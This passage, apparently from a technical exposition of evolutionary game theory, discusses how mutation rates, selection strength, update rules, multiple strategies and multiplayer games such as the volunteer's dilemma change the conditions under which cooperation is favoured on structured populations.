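On the ring of five with u = 0.2, g1 is 0.545, g2 is 0.682 and g3 is 0.5. Under DB, the benefit must therefore exceed 7 times the cost, compared with 6 times when mutation is rare, and sigma is 1.33. For BD on the same ring, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives a sigma of 0.47. Both values are slightly above the simulated ones, but the simulations had to detect very small effects. Changing T by 0.06, roughly the gap for DB, moves the average share of cooperators by less than 0.0001.

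Mutation counts as rare only when the mutation rate u is well below 1/N, because the ancestral lines of two neighbours take N - 1 ticks on average to meet. In a population of N = 1,000, even u = 0.001 will often give neighbours different strategies.

On an infinite tree, the DB condition becomes

b/c > k / [(k - 1) × g1].

A cooperator competing for a vacancy now has on average g1 × (k - 1) more cooperating neighbours than its rival, instead of one more. As u approaches zero, g1 approaches 1/(k - 1) and the condition becomes b/c > k again. The next table applies the formulas to infinite populations.

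| u | Ring, DB | Square grid, DB | Tree with k = 4, DB | Ring, BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.53 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 1.44 | 1.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 1.22 | -0.27 |

Each individual has the same number of neighbours on the grid as on the tree, and sigma is the same on both when mutation is rare. More frequent mutation lowers sigma more on the grid, so loops affect sigma only when mutation is not rare. At u = 0.1, neighbours are identical by descent more often on the grid than on the tree (0.35 against 0.28), but so are individuals three steps apart (0.24 against 0.13). The condition depends on the difference between these two probabilities, which is smaller on the grid.

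Allen and colleagues checked their DB thresholds in simulations with w = 0.01 on a 20-by-20 grid and on random regular graphs with 400 players and k = 3. The results agreed with the formulas for infinite graphs. Allen and colleagues also proved that BD never favours cooperation in the donation game on the symmetric graphs they studied, whatever the mutation rate.

The last column of the table includes a negative sigma. On an infinite ring under BD, the formula reduces to

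sigma = (1 - u - s)/(1 - u + s), where s = √[u(2 - u)],

which is negative when u exceeds about 0.29. Raising R then makes cooperators less abundant. Inside a block of cooperators, a higher R leads to more births, and each newborn replaces another cooperator. Without mutation this changes nothing, but with mutation the newborn is a defector with probability u/2. Under DB, everybody dies at the same rate, so success does not speed up this loss.

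### How small w must be

The theorem fixes N and then lets w tend to zero. The first-order formulas require a smaller w in a larger population, because small advantages accumulate while a strategy spreads. In the earlier example with fifty cooperators among 100 players, Chen's formula for regular graphs would give the cooperators a more than 100 per cent chance of taking over at w = 0.25. With 10,000 players, half of them cooperators, the result already exceeds 100 per cent at w = 0.002. The formulas can therefore predict the size of the effect only when w is small compared with 1/N.

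The direction of the effect can be more robust. On a long ring under DB with fitness exp(w × payoff), which is approximately 1 + w × payoff for small w, the chance of winning a competition depends only on w times the payoff difference. The border condition found earlier, 3R + S > T + 3P, therefore holds for every positive w, provided the ring is long enough that the few steps with very small blocks do not matter. But the ring is a special case because selection cannot change the shape of its clusters, which it can do on a grid.

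Frequent mutation also relaxes the requirement on w, since distant ancestry no longer matters. Allen and colleagues require w to be well below 1/m, where m is the number of individuals who affect a given individual's fitness. Under DB these are the individuals within three steps, so m is about 25 on a square grid, regardless of population size.

Durrett takes the limits in the opposite order, making N infinite first and then letting w tend to zero. This matters because chance alone takes on the order of N generations to eliminate one of the strategies in a well-mixed population, while selection takes on the order of 1/w generations to have a substantial effect. If w is much smaller than 1/N, chance usually decides the outcome, and the favoured strategy has an average share only slightly above one half. If N is infinite, selection has unlimited time to act, however small w is.

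The same inequality therefore has different consequences in the two limits. In a suitable stag hunt on one of Durrett's lattices, the favoured strategy takes over every finite region, whereas in a small population under weak selection it wins slightly more often than the other strategy. *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection* (2015) covers a finite version of these lattices, with opposite edges joined to form a torus.

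Simulations suggest that the critical ratio remains useful somewhat beyond the limit of weak selection. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* tested it under DB on four kinds of irregular random graph, each with 100 players, with c = 1 and w = 0.025. With these values, cooperating reduces fitness by 2.5 per cent, as an earlier experiment had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. On these graphs, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over passed 1/N at close to the predicted benefit, even though w × N was 2.5, which is not small.

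### Why there is no general formula for strong selection

Under weak selection, sigma can be calculated from pairs of individuals. Under strong selection, payoffs change which arrangements of strategies occur, so the calculation may have to track whole arrangements. With 20 players and two strategies, there are 190 pairs but more than a million arrangements.

In 2015, Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved that no method can avoid this growth in general unless P = NP. According to *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, their result rules out both a general closed-form solution and an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of N. If P = NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

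This result means that no general method can replace the sigma rule at arbitrary selection strength while requiring as little computation. It concerns the hardest cases, so exact solutions are still possible for particular graphs such as stars. It also does not make a single run of the process hard to simulate.

### When stronger selection reverses the prediction

McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, calculated exact fixation probabilities on rings and stars for a wide range of selection strengths. They first chose how fitness depends on payoff. The usual formula, 1 + w × payoff, can become negative when selection is strong. They also wanted competition to be unaffected by a bonus that everybody receives. Only exp(w × payoff) meets these and a few other natural requirements.

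One of their examples is a ring of ten players under DB, with b = 4 and c = 1. Cooperators are favoured under weak selection because b/c = 4 exceeds the exact critical ratio of 8/3. The result is the same whether a cooperator divides the benefit equally between its two neighbours or gives all of it to one of them at random, because both versions have the same average payoffs and only averages matter under weak selection.

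Under stronger selection, the result depends on how cooperators give the benefit. ρ_C stays above ρ_D at every strength shown if they divide it among their neighbours, but ρ_D eventually overtakes ρ_C if they give it all to one neighbour. When a cooperator next to a pair of adjacent defectors dies, the nearer defector competes with the next cooperator along for the vacancy.

- With divided benefits, the defector has earned 2 and the cooperator 3. Strong selection almost always picks the cooperator.
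- With concentrated benefits, the cooperator that died gave its whole benefit of 4 to one of the two competitors. Half the time this was the defector, and then the cooperator has at most 3, so the defector almost always wins.

Defectors can keep spreading under strong selection when benefits are concentrated. A lone cooperator earns -1 in both versions and competes with defectors who earn 0, so its chance of spreading shrinks as the selection strength w grows.

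Stronger selection can also help cooperators. McAvoy and colleagues studied a star of ten players under BD, with b = 5 and c = 1, where each cooperator pays c once and divides b among its neighbours. Weak selection works against cooperators, but at intermediate strengths ρ_C exceeds both ρ_D and its neutral value. A leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so a cooperating hub receives the full b from every cooperating leaf while paying c once. It then reproduces far more often than any other player and fills the leaves with cooperators.

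Selection must be weak enough for chance to produce this arrangement, but strong enough to act on it. If mutants arise among newborns on a star of 2,000 players, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over peaks at nearly 140 times its neutral value, but it is below that value when selection is very weak.

The result on the star of ten is different for the ordinary donation game, in which a cooperator gives b to each neighbour and loses c each time. If mutants appear in random places, defectors do better at every strength of selection. If mutants arise among newborns, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D when selection is strong enough, even though ρ_C is below its neutral value. In a population of cooperators, the hub's payoff is so high that it produces nearly all the offspring, so new defectors appear on the leaves, where they have little chance of spreading.

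The word "favoured" also becomes ambiguous. It can mean that cooperators have better chances than defectors, better chances than under neutral drift, or chances that slightly stronger selection would improve. McAvoy and colleagues distinguish four tests whose results diverge as selection becomes stronger. Under weak selection, the four reduce to the two fixation tests from the opening section.

### Copying the best neighbour

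The theorem requires a small w to have a small effect on every transition probability. Imitating the best neighbour breaks this requirement. Under this rule, a random individual adopts the strategy of whoever has the highest payoff among itself and its neighbours. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so even a tiny w has the same effect as a large one. At w = 0 everybody is equally fit and the individual chooses at random, but at any positive w the choice is certain unless there is a tie. The transition probabilities therefore jump at w = 0 and have no first-order term.

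On a ring, comparisons between neighbors' payoffs replace the sigma rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator at a border earns (R + S)/2, which is less than the (T + P)/2 earned by the defector beside it, so the defector never switches. The cooperator compares the defector's payoff with that of the next cooperator in its own block, which is R if that next cooperator has cooperators on both sides.

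- If (T + P)/2 > R, the cooperator switches and defectors advance.
- If (T + P)/2 < R, neither player switches and the border stays where it is.

In the donation game, defectors advance when b is less than 2c, and the border does not move when b is more than 2c, however large b is. Under DB, cooperators would instead advance on average whenever b exceeds 2c, and faster the larger b is. Nowak and May's 1992 grid simulations also used a deterministic rule, so the theorem does not cover them.

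### Rules that prefer one strategy

Biased mutation violates the theorem's symmetry assumption. If a mutant becomes a cooperator with probability v instead of 1/2, the average share of cooperators without selection is v. If v = 0.1, no payoffs can lift that share above one half when selection is weak enough, so the original test can't show whether selection favors cooperation. One can ask instead whether selection raises the share above v.

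In a very large well-mixed population with frequent mutation, the share stays close to v. Selection raises it when cooperators earn more than defectors at that share:

vR + (1 - v)S > vT + (1 - v)P.

With v = 1/2 this is R + S > T + P, the sigma rule with sigma = 1. With v = 0.1 it becomes 0.1R + 0.9S > 0.1T + 0.9P. Because most players are defectors, P counts nine times as much as R. The sigma rule gives these two payoffs the same weight, so no value of sigma reproduces this condition.

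### Payoffs that depend on position

The sigma rule also assumes that the same four payoffs apply to every meeting. This assumption fails if a cooperator produces one benefit and divides it among its neighbours on an irregular graph. On a star with nine leaves, a cooperating hub gives each leaf b/9 at a cost of c/9, while a cooperating leaf gives the hub b at a cost of c. When hub and leaf both cooperate, the hub earns b - c/9 from the meeting and the leaf earns b/9 - c, so mutual cooperation has no single payoff R.

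McAvoy and Wakeley extend the theorem to such games. Each ordered pair of positions has its own payoffs and two coefficients, one for R - P and one for S - T. The contributions of all pairs add up to the first-order change in the average share of cooperators. If all pairs have the same payoffs, the coefficients combine into one sigma again. On regular graphs, dividing the benefit only rescales the payoffs, so the ordinary rule is enough.

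The effect of mutation is less predictable for these games. McAvoy and Wakeley compared divided benefits with the ordinary donation game under DB and total payoffs. They found that the mutation rate could determine both whether selection favoured cooperation and which way of distributing benefits did better. The effect did not always weaken steadily as mutation increased, although it must vanish when every newborn is a mutant.

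### Three or more strategies need two coefficients

With n strategies, selection favours a strategy if its average share exceeds 1/n. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, proved that, under mild assumptions and weak selection, two coefficients determine when this happens. Their condition uses five payoffs:

- **own**: what the strategy earns against itself;
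- **matched**: what players earn when both use the same strategy, averaged over all n strategies;
- **earned**: what the strategy earns on average against all n strategies;
- **conceded**: what all n strategies earn on average against it;
- **overall**: the average of all n² payoffs.

Selection favours the strategy when

[sigma1 × (own - matched) + earned - conceded] + sigma2 × (earned - overall) > 0.

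The first bracket takes the two-strategy comparison from the sigma rule, with sigma1 in place of sigma, and averages it over all opponents. The sigma2 term compares the strategy's payoff with the population average when all strategies are equally common. When mutation is rare, sigma2 vanishes because the population hardly ever contains more than two strategies at once. The values of sigma from the earlier sections can then be used for sigma1.

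With frequent mutation, many strategies are present together and the second term matters. In a large well-mixed population, sigma1 is 1 and sigma2 is N × u. Neither coefficient depends on n, so calculating them for three strategies gives the condition for any number. For two strategies, the condition reduces to the ordinary rule with

sigma = (2 × sigma1 + sigma2)/(2 + sigma2).

Tarnita and colleagues apply the condition to repeated donation games with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. If the game has very many rounds, a defector earns b per round against an unconditional cooperator and almost nothing against the other two strategies. For always defecting, own is 0, matched is 2(b - c)/3, earned is b/3, conceded is -c/3 and overall is 5(b - c)/9. With rare mutation, selection works against defectors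 when

2 × sigma1 × (b - c) > b + c.

In a large well-mixed population, this requires b > 3c even though the game is repeated almost endlessly. On a long ring under DB, sigma1 is 3 and b > 1.4c is enough. If mutation is so frequent that only the second term matters, the condition is b > 2.5c.

The calculation is also harder for most games with three or more strategies, because McAvoy and Wakeley's method then needs triples of individuals and the number of equations grows as N³ instead of N².

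### Larger groups need more coefficients

In a game with more than two players, payoffs can depend on the number of cooperators in the group in a way that pairwise games cannot reproduce. Let C_j be a cooperator's payoff when j of the other players cooperate, and D_j a defector's. A three-player game has six payoffs, C_0 to C_2 and D_0 to D_2.

Exchanging the names of the strategies pairs these payoffs, just as it pairs R with P and S with T in the two-player proof. C_2 goes with D_0, C_1 with D_1, and C_0 with D_2. The condition is therefore

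s0 × (C_0 - D_2) + s1 × (C_1 - D_1) + s2 × (C_2 - D_0) > 0.

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the rule needs one number for a two-player game, two for a three-player game, and up to d - 1 for a game with d players.

Peña and colleagues calculated the weights for a ring under DB on which each individual plays one game together with its two neighbours. If the weights add up to 1, they are

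s0 = 1/[2(N - 2)], s1 = 1/2, s2 = (N - 3)/[2(N - 2)].

On a long ring, s0 goes to zero and the condition becomes C_1 + C_2 > D_0 + D_1. The condition omits C_0 and D_2 because no player has two neighbours of the other strategy, except in very small blocks. In a large well-mixed population, all three weights are 1/3.

The volunteer's dilemma shows why one number is not enough. Everybody in the group receives a benefit B if at least one member volunteers. In one version every volunteer pays the full cost K, and in another the volunteers share K equally.

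| Population | Weights s0, s1, s2 | Each volunteer pays K | Volunteers share K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring of five | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | B/K > 3 | B/K > 1.58 |
| large well-mixed | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | B/K > 3 | B/K > 1.83 |
| long ring | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | B/K > 2 | B/K > 0.83 |

The ring of five and the large well-mixed population have the same threshold when each volunteer bears the full cost, but different thresholds when volunteers share it. This could not happen in two-player games, because there the critical ratio in the donation game determines the condition for every other game.

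Population structure can also make volunteering harder under DB. In simulations of the full-cost version with 100 players, Peña and colleagues found that volunteering needed a higher B/K on lattices and rings with six or more neighbours per player than in a well-mixed population. Their approximation for graphs without loops had predicted a lower one.
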